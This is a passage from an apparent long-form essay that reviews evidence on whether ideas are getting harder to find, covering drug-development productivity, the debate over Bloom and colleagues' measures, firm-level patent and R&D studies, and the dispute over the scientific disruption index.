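Screening more compounds helps when the test is good. Scannell and Bosley object to spending on speed before validity, particularly since few people in the industry would notice a 0.1 change in a correlation, while a tenfold gain in speed is easy to measure and report to managers.

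They use this result to explain Eroom's law. Good animal models of bacterial infection and high blood pressure led to good drugs, which became cheap generics, so companies had little reason to keep using the models. Research moved to diseases such as Alzheimer's, where the models are poor and remain in use because they have not led to cures. On this account, companies have used up the diseases with good models, but chemists can still make a practically unlimited number of compounds, and many proteins that drugs might act on remain untried.

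Scannell and Bosley's calculations show that a small loss of predictive validity could have cancelled out enormous gains in speed. When they used distributions other than the bell curve, the results were often similar but sometimes different. They present the actual fall in validity as a hypothesis, because measuring it directly would mean giving large numbers of untested compounds to people. They note that the diseases with the best models are mostly the ones with good generic drugs, but they have no historical measurements of validity to compare with the fall in approvals.

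One obstacle to heavy investment in more valid models is that rivals can share the benefit. Once a company publishes early trial results, competitors learn which biological mechanism its drug targets and can develop their own drugs for it without having paid for the model. Patents protect new molecules much better than they protect this kind of knowledge. In 2018 about 1,500 cancer compounds were in human trials, and Scannell writes that nearly everyone involved considered the models behind them inadequate.

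### The upturn after 2010

Approvals per dollar stopped falling around 2010. Pande, Richardson and Conde (2020), in *Journal Club*, a post for the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, describe that year as an apparent inflection point. The FDA has since approved roughly twice as many new drugs a year as before. Bloom and colleagues find that research productivity was down 11-fold in 2007 but only 5-fold by 2014, which means it more than doubled in seven years. Ending the comparison in 2014 makes the recovery look stronger, because 2014 and 2015 were among the best years for approvals in their data.

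Scannell's essay calls the upturn modest compared with the earlier fall, but he later told Lubroth that the number of drugs per billion dollars had "bumped around flat" since 2010. If approvals doubled while approvals per dollar stayed level, research spending must have roughly doubled too. The decline has therefore not resumed, but there has been no sustained recovery. Even a permanent doubling of drugs per billion dollars would undo only one of the six or seven halvings since 1950.

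Companies have also turned towards rare diseases, and the number of eligible patients per new drug has fallen, so a count of approvals overstates the improvement in health. Years of life saved would be a better measure, but Bloom and colleagues' data on this end in 2006 for cancer and 2011 for heart disease.

Predictive validity may also explain the upturn. Many rare diseases and some types of cancer arise from a simple genetic fault. Researchers can reproduce the fault in cells or animals and use a genetic test to find the patients who have it, which makes the laboratory model a better guide to how those patients will respond to a drug. Genetics has helped much less with common diseases in which single faults play a smaller part. This explanation fits both the rise in approvals and the shift to smaller groups of patients. But companies may also have chosen rare diseases for commercial reasons,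 and approval counts alone cannot show how much each factor contributed.

Returns on drug research have not clearly recovered either. Scannell estimates that they have probably been below the cost of capital in recent years. They may have risen slightly lately, mainly because of the GLP-1 drugs for diabetes and obesity, which sell enough to distort the figures for the whole industry.

### Artificial intelligence and the choice of what to test

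Drug companies now use artificial intelligence (AI) to design molecules, predict the structure of proteins and search for new targets. The calculations above suggest that its effect depends on whether it helps companies choose better compounds or only test them faster. Scannell expects AI to be useful but to raise the industry's productivity only modestly in the near term. He argues that it has advanced most in chemistry, which was already becoming easier, and that researchers lack reliable biological data on the diseases that are still hard to treat. He told Lubroth that training a system on results from poor models only produces wrong answers faster.

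His objection is to the data, not to AI itself. Some companies start from human data and use AI to extract more information from it than older methods could. If their predictions match patient outcomes more closely, they gain validity as well as speed, and in Scannell and Bosley's model that combination is far more powerful than either alone. Forecasts based on past tools would then be unreliable.

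Human trial results can show whether AI improves the choice of drugs to test or only makes molecules faster. About 90 per cent of drug projects fail in human trials, although most presumably looked promising in animals or cells. If AI only adds speed, more drugs will enter trials and about the same share will fail. If it improves the choice, a larger share will succeed in the trials that measure whether a drug works against the disease. Early safety trials are much weaker evidence, because a well-designed molecule can be harmless and still do nothing for the patient.

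## Is the measured decline real, or produced by the method?

Every decline described so far depends on the unit used to measure progress. Bloom and colleagues use percentages for chips, crops and the whole economy, approvals for drugs, and years of life for diseases. Critics object that other units would turn some of the declines into increases. Other economists have instead studied the records of individual firms, where research appears to work at least as well as in the 1970s.

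### Two results from the same chips

*Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, September 2021) recalculated the chip result with a different unit. By its figures, a chip gained about 1.16 million times as many transistors per year in 2014 as in 1971, while research effort grew 18-fold. If each idea adds a fixed percentage of transistors, the flow of ideas stayed constant and research productivity fell 18-fold. If each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, the flow of ideas grew 1.16 million-fold and research productivity rose about 64,000-fold. Transistor counts alone cannot show which assumption is right, because a steady flow of percentage improvements and a fast-growing flow of fixed-size ones would produce the same counts.

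With a β of 0.2, each researcher adds a smaller percentage to a chip's transistor count than before but far more transistors, so the two results are consistent. The example reveals no mistake in the arithmetic, but the chip data support the claim that "ideas are getting harder to find" only if percentages are the right unit.

For chips, percentage gains are probably the right measure of progress. A thousand extra transistors would have made a large difference to a chip that held 3,500 of them in 1973, but nobody would notice them on a chip that holds billions. This is an argument about usefulness, though, and it is little evidence of how hard the engineers had to think.

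Guzey and colleagues separate the two questions with an invented example. A fixed number of researchers improves a wheat yield that starts at 100 bushels an acre. The yield grows by 3 per cent a year at first and by 2 per cent forty years later, so each researcher's percentage contribution has fallen by a third. But 2 per cent of the yield is by then 5.4 bushels, up from 3 at the start, so each researcher adds 80 per cent more wheat. Measured in either unit, the fixed workforce has clearly failed to sustain exponential growth. Whether ideas about wheat have become harder to find depends on whether one idea raises the yield by a set percentage or by a set number of bushels.

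Bloom and colleagues acknowledged this when they called their definition a convenience. Guzey and colleagues complain that Bloom's team dropped the caveat when writing for a wider public. In *MIT Sloan Management Review*, Bloom and colleagues told managers that "unique, original, and untapped ideas are getting more expensive to find", without explaining that they had defined an idea as a percentage improvement.

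### Progress in a straight line

Bloom and colleagues measure medical progress in years because life expectancy tends to rise by a steady amount, and Guzey and colleagues call this reasoning circular. If economists choose whichever unit makes past progress look steady, the flow of ideas is constant by construction, and measured research productivity depends only on the number of researchers. The choice is also inconsistent, because crop yields have risen linearly too, yet Bloom and colleagues measure their growth in percentages. Life expectancy has not risen at a single rate either, since it gained 0.38 years per year between 1900 and 1949 but only 0.18 between 1950 and 2010.

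The charge of inconsistency is fair, but it does little damage to the results. Switching from percentages to fixed amounts multiplies research productivity by the level of the output. The switch can therefore change a result only by as much as the output itself has grown. Applying this rule to the earlier figures gives:

| Output and period | Growth in its level | Research productivity, percentage gains | Research productivity, fixed gains |
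|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip, 1971–2014 | 1.16 million-fold | fell 18-fold | rose 64,000-fold |
| Corn yield, 1969–2009, seed research | about 2-fold | fell 52-fold | fell about 26-fold |
| Corn yield, 1969–2009, seed and protection research | about 2-fold | fell 12-fold | fell about 6-fold |
| US TFP, 1930s–2000s | about 3-fold | fell 41-fold | fell about 14-fold |

Chips are the only case in which output grew faster than research effort, so the new unit reverses the result only for them. The choice of unit hardly matters for life expectancy, since one extra year is 1.4 per cent of a 72-year life and 1.3 per cent of a 78-year life.

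Guzey and colleagues need a third rule to turn the medical decline into a rise. Under this rule, each further year of life takes more ideas than the one before, which they find plausible because the risk of death climbs steeply with age. They calculate that research productivity would then have risen 1.2-fold between 1975 and 2006. But the rule builds the rising difficulty into how ideas are counted, so that researchers find ideas as easily as ever but patients need more of them for each year of life they gain.

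TFP may also follow a straight line. Guzey and colleagues plot the American figures since 1950 and see steady yearly gains instead of exponential growth. Thomas Philippon's working paper *Additive Growth* (2022) proposes more generally that TFP rises by constant amounts, not constant percentages. On this view, a falling percentage growth rate is normal, because the same yearly gain is a smaller share of a larger total.

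Linear and exponential growth are hard to tell apart over a few decades. In one series that Guzey and colleagues cite, US total factor productivity (TFP) rose 33 per cent between 1970 and 2019. A straight line and an exponential curve with those endpoints never differ by more than about 1 per cent, which is less than TFP fell during the 1970s. The difference is easier to see in a longer series, although an exponential curve with a slowdown in the middle also looks much like a straight line.

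Even if Philippon is right that TFP rises by the same amount each year, each researcher must have added less to it over time, because American research effort has grown by 4.3 per cent a year.

### The reply from Bloom and his co-authors

Guzey and colleagues sent their essay to the economists they criticised and printed the response, dated 8 September 2021, as an appendix. In the response, Bloom, Jones and their co-authors say they chose exponential growth because living standards in countries like the United States have grown that way for more than a century. They argue that straight-line progress strengthens their case, because if equal yearly gains already take exponentially growing research, exponential gains must take even more. They also ask whether anyone believes that the effective number of researchers working on Moore's law, at constant quality, was the same in 1975 and 2005.

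Guzey and colleagues show how four assumptions could erase the 18-fold rise in chip research, though they do not believe this conclusion themselves. Excluding research unrelated to semiconductors reduces the rise to 8-fold, which is Bloom and colleagues' own narrow estimate. If the number of uses for semiconductors doubled, so that only half of the remaining research concerned processors, the rise would be 4-fold. A slight drop in the ability of chip engineers, as the most talented moved into software, could cancel the rest. If large, ageing companies also wasted half of their researchers' effort, effective research effort would have halved.

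The last three figures are guesses, and all of them have to push in the same direction. Bureaucracy would also be another explanation for the decline rather than evidence against it, since the chip industry would still have needed more people for each doubling. The exercise gives good reason to treat the 18-fold figure as uncertain by a factor of two or more, but little reason to doubt that effort rose.

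### How much could TFP be missing?

Bloom and colleagues rely on total factor productivity to show that new fields have not made up for diminishing returns in old ones, so their broadest claim depends on how accurate that measure is.

A country's total factor productivity (TFP) can evidently stagnate for decades while its engineers and doctors learn a great deal. US TFP fell by about 2 per cent between 1973 and 1982. Guzey and colleagues point out that over the same years the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields grew 16 per cent and life expectancy increased by 2.6 years. Italy's TFP was 5 per cent lower in 2019 than in 1970, although its GDP per person had doubled, and British and French TFP were both lower in 2019 than in 2003. The American statisticians who publish the US TFP figures warn that these combine many influences, including energy use and managerial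 skill.

TFP also misses most of the value of free goods. Encyclopaedia Britannica's sales counted towards GDP, but Wikipedia, which largely replaced it, has almost no sales. Guzey and colleagues ask readers to imagine earning $200,000 and having to give up either the internet or half their salary. Anyone who would give up the money gets at least $100,000 a year of value from the internet, and hardly any of that appears in economic statistics.

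The measurement error needed to explain away the decline depends on the starting date. If the 1930s figures are right, research productivity has stayed constant since then only if true TFP growth in the 2000s was 41 times the measured rate. If measured growth were 1 per cent a year, true growth would have to be 41 per cent, which is absurd. Since the 1980s, however, research productivity has fallen only 1.7-fold, and at the same measured rate, 0.7 percentage points of unmeasured growth a year would cancel the fall. Someone who values the internet at half their salary would have gained about 1.4 per cent a year over thirty years, so an average gain of half that size would be enough.

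Mismeasurement can explain the decline only if unmeasured growth has increased, because earlier decades had unrecorded benefits too. For example, TFP leaves out longer lives, and life expectancy rose twice as fast in the first half of the twentieth century as it did afterwards. Mismeasurement could plausibly account for the decline since the 1980s, but not for most of the decline since the 1930s.

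### Sales growth at listed companies

Bloom and colleagues also looked for the decline within firms, partly because the case studies cover so few products. They used Compustat, a database of companies listed on the US stock market, and began with 15,128 firms that had reported research spending since 1980. They measured output as growth in a firm's sales, stock-market value, number of employees or sales per worker, averaged over a decade. They prefer sales and employment because, in many economic models, a firm with a better product hires more people until its sales per worker are no higher than other firms'.

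Bloom and colleagues included a firm only if it had at least three years of growth figures in a decade and appeared in two consecutive decades. They left out 2008 and 2009 because of the financial crisis, and they dropped any decade in which a firm's output shrank, on the grounds that innovation does not make a company smaller. These rules left 1,712 firms for a comparison of sales over two decades and only 149 over four.

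| Measure of output | Fall in research productivity over two decades | Over three decades | Over four decades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 3.9-fold | 9.2-fold | 40-fold |
| Stock-market value | 3.4-fold | 6.3-fold | 14-fold |
| Employment | 2.8-fold | 18-fold | 32-fold |
| Sales per worker | 2.2-fold | 2.5-fold | 3.5-fold |

Averaged across all these samples, research productivity fell by about 9 per cent a year. On the sales measure, however, it rose at 22 per cent of the firms observed for two decades and at 15 per cent of those observed for four. Romer's model would predict constant research productivity, but it was roughly constant at fewer than 5 per cent of firms.

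Excluding shrinking firms has only a modest effect on the measured decline. When Bloom and colleagues kept those firms and set their growth at 1 per cent, the three-decade fall in sales per unit of research went from 9.2-fold to 7.9-fold. Limiting the fastest growers in the same way brought it to 6.0-fold.

A harder problem is that companies grow more slowly as they get bigger. Even with excellent laboratories, a giant cannot double its sales in two years as a small firm can. The 149 firms in the longest comparison had survived since the 1980s, and their research effort had grown nearly 14-fold. Some of the 40-fold fall in their measured research productivity must reflect this normal slowdown. The fall is by far the smallest when the measure is sales per worker, which depends less on company size, although that sample also contains different firms whose research effort grew more slowly.

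Boeing and Hünermund (2020) applied the same method to firms in Germany and China and, as Nintil notes, measured a decline outside the United States too. This makes a purely American cause, such as US regulation, less likely. The replication doesn't resolve objections to the method, because it has the same weaknesses as the original.

### Patents at every American employer

The share of domestic patents held by Compustat firms fell from 63 per cent in the late 1970s to 55 per cent by the 2010s. Fort and colleagues therefore used confidential census records to link patents to all private US employers outside farming, from 1977 to 2021. They asked separately whether research still produces ideas and whether ideas still produce growth.

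The study uses patents to measure ideas, in three ways: all patents granted, citations from other firms' patents, and "breakthroughs", the patents whose text differs most from earlier patents and most resembles later ones. Patents per dollar of research, adjusted for consumer prices, rose to about 1.5 times their initial level by the 2010s. Citations and breakthroughs per dollar also ended higher than they began. Patents per dollar fell among the listed companies in Compustat, so the older finding of a decline came partly from studying only listed companies. Manufacturers' share of breakthroughs dropped from 73 per cent in the 1970s to 12 per cent in the 2010s, as the share from software and other service firms grew.

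Fort and colleagues adjust for prices, while Bloom and colleagues divide by wages. If skilled wages rose faster than prices, dividing by wages would make the increase in patents per researcher larger.

They next compared each firm with itself over time. The elasticity of patents to research, which is the percentage change in a firm's patents that accompanies a 1 per cent change in its research spending, rose from 0.26 in the late 1970s to 0.48 in the 2010s. Both figures still mean diminishing returns within a firm, since patents rose by a smaller percentage than research spending.

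Fort and colleagues also tested whether firms came to patent less for a given amount of research. They ran 18 versions of the test, with different measures of ideas and research, and found a clear decline in only two. One of those two, though, is the most direct version, which compares patents granted with research spending. The same calculation produced the rise in elasticity from 0.26 to 0.48. Extra spending brought a larger proportional gain in patents than before, but from a lower baseline.

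In the second half of the study, the link between ideas and growth also held up. If a firm's stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster over five years, its sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster in 1977–1982 and 3.7 points faster in 2012–2017. The slowdown appeared in the part of growth that a firm's own patents did not predict, which rose until the early 1990s and then declined. Between 2007 and 2012, sales at patenting firms fell by about 6 per cent, even though their new patents alone predicted a 2 per cent rise.

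### Higher returns that last for less time

Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) reach a similar conclusion without using patent data in *The Rising Returns to R&D*. They linked the research spending of US manufacturers to the productivity of their factories between 1976 and 2018, using more than 670,000 yearly observations. Doubling a firm's research was associated with about 0.7 per cent higher total factor productivity in its factories at the start of the period and 1.3 per cent at the end.

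Ando and colleagues also estimated how much yearly revenue a firm gains from one more dollar of accumulated research. Under the usual assumption that research loses 15 per cent of its value each year, the gain rose from 9 cents in 1976–1991 to nearly 24 cents in 2008–2018. They add that if research productivity had been collapsing inside firms, managers should have complained and cut their budgets, but they did neither. This argument is weaker than it seems, because a company with a growing market may be willing to pay more for each improvement.

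In theory, firms should not leave such high returns unexploited. They should invest until the return on research matches its cost, which depends on the price of research, interest rates and how fast the results lose their value. Interest rates and the after-tax price of research had both fallen, so Ando and colleagues conclude that innovations must be going out of date faster. VisiCalc, the first successful spreadsheet for personal computers, went out of date quickly. It came out in 1979, soon had more than 18 rivals and lost its market to Lotus in 1983.

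Researchers estimated the speed of obsolescence from how much firms cut their own research when rivals spent more on theirs. By this estimate, research lost about 12 per cent of its value a year in the first period and 32 per cent in the last. At those rates, the time an innovation takes to lose half its value fell from about five years to less than two. As obsolescence speeds up, more of an industry's research goes into replacing recent products, which may explain how research can succeed at each firm while overall growth stays slow.

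Ando and colleagues suggest that returns after subtracting obsolescence may have stayed about level, but their estimates do not fit this well. With each period's own rate of obsolescence, the estimated yearly return rises from about 7 or 8 per cent to about 50 per cent before subtracting obsolescence, and from about −5 to about 20 per cent after subtracting it. Manufacturers are unlikely to have kept investing at a loss for 15 years, so the levels of these estimates are unreliable. There is suggestive evidence that obsolescence became faster, but how much faster is uncertain.

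### Are patents the same thing as ideas?

Firms keep many inventions secret, patents vary enormously in value, and changes in law or business habits can raise the number of patents without any change in the number of inventions. Fort and colleagues acknowledge these problems, and concede that patented ideas might be getting easier to find while more important unpatented ones get harder to find. Their best defence is that a growing stock of patents predicted more growth than before, whereas it should have predicted less if firms had been patenting ever more trivial inventions. Measures based on citations and breakthroughs also support them, although these have problems of their own.

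The dispute over units also applies here, because Fort and colleagues count new patents per dollar, while Bloom and colleagues measure percentage growth per researcher. In Romer's model, each researcher should find twice as many new ideas once the stock of ideas has doubled. If new ideas per dollar rose only 1.5-fold while the stock doubled, β would be about 0.4. Each dollar of research would then produce more new ideas but less percentage growth in the stock. Fort and colleagues note that more patents from each extra dollar need not mean faster growth in the stock of patents.

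### What happens outside the firm

Company records measure what an innovation does for the company that made it. If a firm designs a better phone and takes customers from a rival, its sales rise, but much of the gain is the rival's loss. If other firms learn from the design, the economy gains more than the inventor does. Studies of single firms can therefore overstate or understate the value of research to everyone else. Growth theory depends on these benefits to others, because ideas are non-rival.

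Fort and colleagues capture such spillovers only within a trend shared by all firms in a period, which also includes the effects of recessions, regulation and everything else they do not measure. That trend is the part that weakened. One explanation they offer is that large companies have become better at keeping rivals from using their ideas. Another possibility is that new ideas are less useful to other firms than those of the 1970s were. Their data cannot distinguish between the two, and the second would be a version of the original claim.

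### Cause and correlation

Neither the patent results nor the sales results prove that research caused the gains. A promising new technology will probably lead a firm to spend more on research, file more patents and sell more. Fort and colleagues answer that such opportunities would have to grow over time to produce a rising elasticity, which would itself suggest that ideas are not running out. This answer is incomplete because the elasticity could also rise if the gap between promising and stagnant technologies widened, even while the average firm's prospects got worse.

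Ando and colleagues try to isolate the effect of research using changes in federal tax credits, which make research cheaper for some firms than for others. They predict each firm's research from its tax credit and relate the prediction to productivity, and the results are almost identical. But the prediction also appears to include each firm's average level of research. If so, most of the comparison is still between firms that always do a lot of research and firms that do little, and these may differ in many other ways. Comparing each firm only with itself gives smaller effects, though these also rise over time.

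Bloom and colleagues do not establish what caused the decline, because anything that lowers growth, such as bad management or a financial crisis, also lowers their measure of research productivity.

### Three claims in one phrase

The least supported interpretation of "ideas are getting harder to find" is that each researcher produces fewer ideas. Patents per research dollar have risen among US firms since 1977, and for chips, whether ideas per researcher have fallen depends entirely on how much progress counts as one idea. Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, but critics of the patent evidence have no better count that shows a fall across the economy.

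Declining research productivity can also mean that each idea adds less to growth. Each patent seems to add more to the growth of the firm that owns it than it used to. Whether ideas add less to growth across the whole economy is unclear, because the part of growth that firms' own patents do not predict has declined since the 1990s. Faster obsolescence, weaker spillovers and less useful ideas would all be consistent with that decline.

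The third meaning is that exponential growth takes more and more research. This claim holds up best against the criticism because it does not depend on how a unit of ideas is defined, and linear growth in TFP would strengthen it. Research effort has risen far too much since the 1930s for plausible errors in TFP to offset. Guzey and colleagues quote a 2018 interview in which Romer said he thought Jones was right about the need for some kind of diminishing returns. A forecaster can therefore use β to estimate how much research future growth would take if past conditions continue, but not to determine whether those conditions are laws of discovery or habits of firms and governments that could change.

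## Are scientific papers and patents breaking less new ground?

Research shows up in growth figures and company accounts only after it affects output or sales, which takes decades for many scientific discoveries and never happens for some. People who study science as a whole therefore often look at citations, which show the earlier work a paper or patent draws on. The best-known finding from citations is that papers and patents have become far less "disruptive" since the mid-twentieth century. Critics attribute most of that decline to faults in the data and the measure.

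### How the disruption index works

The disruption index, or CD index, scores a paper by how later authors cite it. To calculate it, researchers collect every later paper, usually from the next five years, that cites either the paper itself or any work in its reference list (its predecessors). They then count three groups:

- F is the number of later papers that cite the focal paper but none of its predecessors.
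- B is the number that cite both.
- P is the number that cite only the predecessors.

disruption index = (F − B) / (F + B + P)

If 60 later papers cite only the focal paper, 30 cite it with its predecessors and 10 cite only the predecessors, the score is (60 − 30) / 100, or 0.3. The maximum is 1, when every later paper that cites the focal paper or its predecessors cites only the focal paper, as one would expect if it made earlier work obsolete. The minimum is −1, when every such paper cites both, which suggests that the focal paper consolidated existing knowledge. Patents are scored the same way.

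### The 2023 study

Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk applied the index to about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents and published the results in *Nature* in 2023. Average scores fell in every broad field. Between 1945 and 2010, the average for papers dropped from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to about zero in the physical sciences. Between 1980 and 2010, the average for patents dropped from 0.38 to 0.03 in drugs and medicine and from 0.30 to 0.06 in computers and communications. An early version of the study, *The decline of disruptive science and technology* (2021), places most of the fall before 1970 for papers and before 1990 for patents.

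Park and his co-authors repeated the analysis with other databases and other versions of the index, and adjusted for changes in citation habits. They also found that, over time, titles used a less varied vocabulary and more often repeated combinations of words from earlier titles.

There may still be plenty of disruptive work even though the average score has fallen by about 90 per cent. Suppose scientists publish 1,000 papers in one year, 100 of them disruptive, and 10,000 in a later year, 300 of them disruptive. The disruptive share has fallen from 10 to 3 per cent, but the number of disruptive papers has tripled.

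### Papers with no recorded references

A paper without references has no predecessors for later papers to cite, so B and P are both zero. Its score is then F/F, which equals 1 once a later paper cites it. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) found 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with a score of exactly 1 in the data behind the *Nature* study. A bug in the plotting software had dropped them from a chart of the scores, but the averages included them.

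These papers made up 4.3 per cent of the 22.5 million that the main analysis drew from Web of Science, a commercial database. But each scores 1, so together they add 0.043 to the average, and the average paper scores only about 0.04. When Holst and colleagues removed them, the decline for papers almost disappeared and the decline for patents shrank substantially.

Web of Science is not openly available, so Holst and colleagues used SciSciNet, a free database in which 97 per cent of the papers with a score of 1 had no recorded references. They checked the original documents for a random sample of 100 such papers and 100 such patents, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did contain references, which the databases had failed to record. Records without references were more common in the early years, so average scores would have fallen as record-keeping improved, even if scientists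 had kept working in the same way.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, reply that SciSciNet is a poor substitute for their own data. Papers with a score of 1 make up 23.1 per cent of the critics' SciSciNet sample. About a fifth of the entries they could match to a more detailed database were not research, including millions of editorials, letters and obituaries. They also found 456 *For Dummies* guides and 26 Dr. Seuss books. Web of Science included 48 of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues checked by hand, and it had recorded the references correctly for 45. The *Nature* study had excluded the other three.

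This answers the hand check well, but it doesn't explain why 972,161 papers in Web of Science scored 1. Park and colleagues argue that some important papers really cite nothing, such as the 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on quantum entanglement. A few famous examples don't show how many of the 972,161 papers really cite nothing.

They also responded by using the critics' own statistical model, which adjusts for papers without references. The predicted score for papers in the Web of Science data still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, and the predicted score for patents fell by 0.155 between 1980 and 2010. The original averages for papers had fallen by 0.48 in the social sciences and 0.36 in the physical sciences, so roughly a fifth of the decline for papers remains. Perhaps half of the decline for patents remains. These fractions are rough because the model also adjusts for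 other changes in citation habits.

Park and colleagues emphasise that a fall of 0.082 is about as large as the gap between an average paper, at 0.040, and a Nobel-winning one, at 0.131. The comparison makes the fall sound very large, but it also shows that the index is poor at identifying important work, since a Nobel-winning paper typically scores far below a cited editorial.

### Longer reference lists

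A second bias would remain even if every record were complete. An average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. As reference lists grow, a paper's predecessors collect more citations from authors who have no reason to mention the paper itself. If P rises from 10 to 110 in the example above while F and B stay the same, the score drops from 0.3 to 0.15, even though those who cite the focal paper are no more likely to cite its predecessors too.

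Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, rewrite the index to show why this happens:

disruption index = [(F − B) / (F + B)] ÷ [1 + P / (F + B)]

The first bracket always lies between −1 and 1. If scientists publish n papers a year with r references each, P grows roughly in proportion to n × r, the total number of citations. F + B grows only in proportion to n, because each later paper can cite the focal paper just once. P / (F + B) therefore grows with r, which pushes the index towards zero. Reference lists have lengthened by about 1.8 per cent a year, a rate that doubles their length about every 39 years.

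Petersen and colleagues then simulated citation networks that grew at realistic rates. The average index fell by about as much as in the *Nature* study, although nothing in the simulation represented originality. When they stopped reference lists from growing beyond 34 entries, the decline reversed.

They also used a change at the journal *PNAS*, which from 2011 let authors choose a longer, online-only format. Among 18,644 articles, the longer ones averaged 57 references, compared with 41 for the others, but had similar numbers of authors and citations. The longer articles' scores were slightly closer to zero, and the extra references accounted for the whole difference. Petersen and colleagues examined 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015. After they adjusted for longer reference lists and similar changes, the trend over the whole period was negligible, with a slight rise after 2005.

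The simulation shows only that longer reference lists could have produced the decline. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* that the 1995–2015 data begin long after the steepest fall. They add that Petersen and colleagues left out papers with fewer than 10 references, which may have removed some of the most disruptive work.

One way to reduce the problem is to count how many papers score above zero and ignore the size of the scores. P appears only in the denominator, so it can shrink a positive score but never make it negative. Wu and colleagues cite an analysis of 41 million papers in which the share scoring above zero fell from nearly 50 per cent in 1965 to under 20 per cent in 2020. But missing references also give old papers positive scores. And an author who lists 50 works instead of 7 is more likely to cite both a paper and one of its predecessors,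 which moves that citation from F to B.

The patent data have a similar fault. Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2023), in *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents*, pointed out that the database leaves out early patents' references to patents granted before its starting date. Restoring these references greatly reduces the decline, and highly disruptive patents became more common again after 2008, especially in information technology.

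### The exchange in *Nature*

On 12 August 2026, *Nature* published the critique by Holst and colleagues with a reply from Park, Leahey and Funk. The critics had softened their title to say only that errors in the data "can partially drive" the decline. But Vincent Ginis, who led the critique, told VUB, his university in Brussels, that almost the entire decline disappears once the errors are corrected. He added that this does not show that science is becoming more groundbreaking. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, maintains that the remaining decline is large.

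Holst and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the original Web of Science sample and reported that their criticism applied to it too. Funk told The Economist that they had reconstructed it improperly. Outsiders cannot easily check either claim because the licence prevents Park and his co-authors from sharing the records. Curry and Waltman (2026), in *Disruption eruption*, do not take a side and blame closed data and *Nature*'s three-year delay for prolonging the argument. In late October, Curry (2026), in *Meta Morsels 3*, described the dispute as not fully resolved but saw signs of a possible compromise.

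Park, Leahey and Funk also point to the inventory they co-wrote with Wu and others, which lists 105 studies of trends in disruption. Most report a decline, but many apply similar indices to overlapping databases, so they share the same weaknesses and are not independent confirmations. Studies that don't use citation data are more informative. One analysed the text of US patents and found that their average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Others cover cars, mobile phones, Brazilian dance music and Japanese woodblock prints, which have little bearing on science.

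Wu and colleagues argue that a purely mechanical error would affect every field, yet disruption rose in fetal surgery and, after 2014, in AI research. This is reasonable evidence that the index measures something real. Papers probably break with earlier work less often on average than in 1945, but the fall is much smaller than 90 per cent.

### Large fields and established papers

In *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects to see how a field's size affects its progress. As the number of papers published in a field each year grew, a larger share of citations went to papers that were already well known, and the list of most-cited papers changed less from year to year. New papers became less likely ever to join that list. The few that did tended to get there quickly, rather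 than gradually as more researchers came across them.

Chu and Evans suggest that researchers with too many papers to read fall back on those already well known in their field, so a good new idea can go unnoticed. If they are right, doubling the number of papers in a large field could bring much less than twice the progress, even if good ideas were as easy to find as before.

Their evidence also has a weakness, because it measures attention rather than discovery. Authors may cite a famous paper out of habit while taking their methods from newer work. The leading papers may also remain the most cited because they are correct and nobody has found anything better. Online search and longer reference lists changed how people cite during the same decades that fields grew, so their effects are hard to separate from the effect of field size.

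### Asking scientists to compare discoveries

In 2018, the entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the physicist Michael Nielsen tried to compare discoveries across decades without using citations. For *Science Is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck*, an article in *The Atlantic*, they asked scientists to pick the more important discovery from pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries in their own field. In physics, 93 researchers from leading departments judged 1,370 pairs. Collison and Nielsen then calculated how often scientists picked a discovery from each decade over one from another decade.

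Physicists rated the discoveries of the 1910s to 1930s, when quantum mechanics was developed, above most later ones. In chemistry and in medicine, discoveries from the second half of the century did slightly better than earlier ones. Collison and Nielsen concluded that scientists were making the most important discoveries at a nearly constant rate, even though their numbers and funding had grown enormously.

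The survey doesn't fully support this conclusion, because the number of Nobel prizes does not grow with science. The committees award one prize a year in each field, to at most three people. If researchers now made ten times as many discoveries of Nobel quality, most would go without a prize and the survey would miss them. But with more candidates to choose from, the winning discoveries should on average have become more important, and in physics they did not. Hindsight may explain part of this, since a discovery from the 1920s has had about 60 more years than one from the 1980s to be applied and enter textbooks. The prizes also leave out younger fields such as computer science, and Collison and Nielsen omitted the 1990s and 2000s because few discoveries from those decades had won prizes yet.

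### Has output per scientist fallen?

The number of papers scientists produce shows little sign of falling. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 2.1 million preprints that linked the use of AI language models to increases of 24 to 89 per cent in papers per researcher, depending on the field and the author's background. But it finds no matching gain in novelty or breakthroughs, so the number of papers is a poor measure of how much scientists discover.

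Major discoveries per scientist have probably declined. The analysis of 41 million papers cited by Wu and colleagues found that the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same between 1965 and 2020. OECD countries have more than three times as many researchers as in 1981, so a steady number of these papers would mean that the number per researcher fell by more than two-thirds. The true fall is probably smaller, because missing references inflate the early count and longer reference lists lower the recent one. But for there to be no fall at all, the number of major discoveries would have had to grow as fast as the number of researchers, and there is no sign of that in the citation data or the Nobel survey.

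Even a well-measured fall in discoveries per scientist would be different from a slowdown in economic growth. Productivity can rise quickly through improvements that consolidate earlier work. Each new chip process builds on the one before, so its patents could easily score low on disruption while the number of transistors doubles. A radical discovery in astronomy, however, may never affect productivity. The timing also matches poorly, since papers' disruption scores fell most steeply before 1970, when the American economy was growing fast. A delay of several decades between discovery and use could reconcile the two trends, but the citation data provide no independent estimate of its length.

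## Why would later ideas be harder to find than earlier ones?

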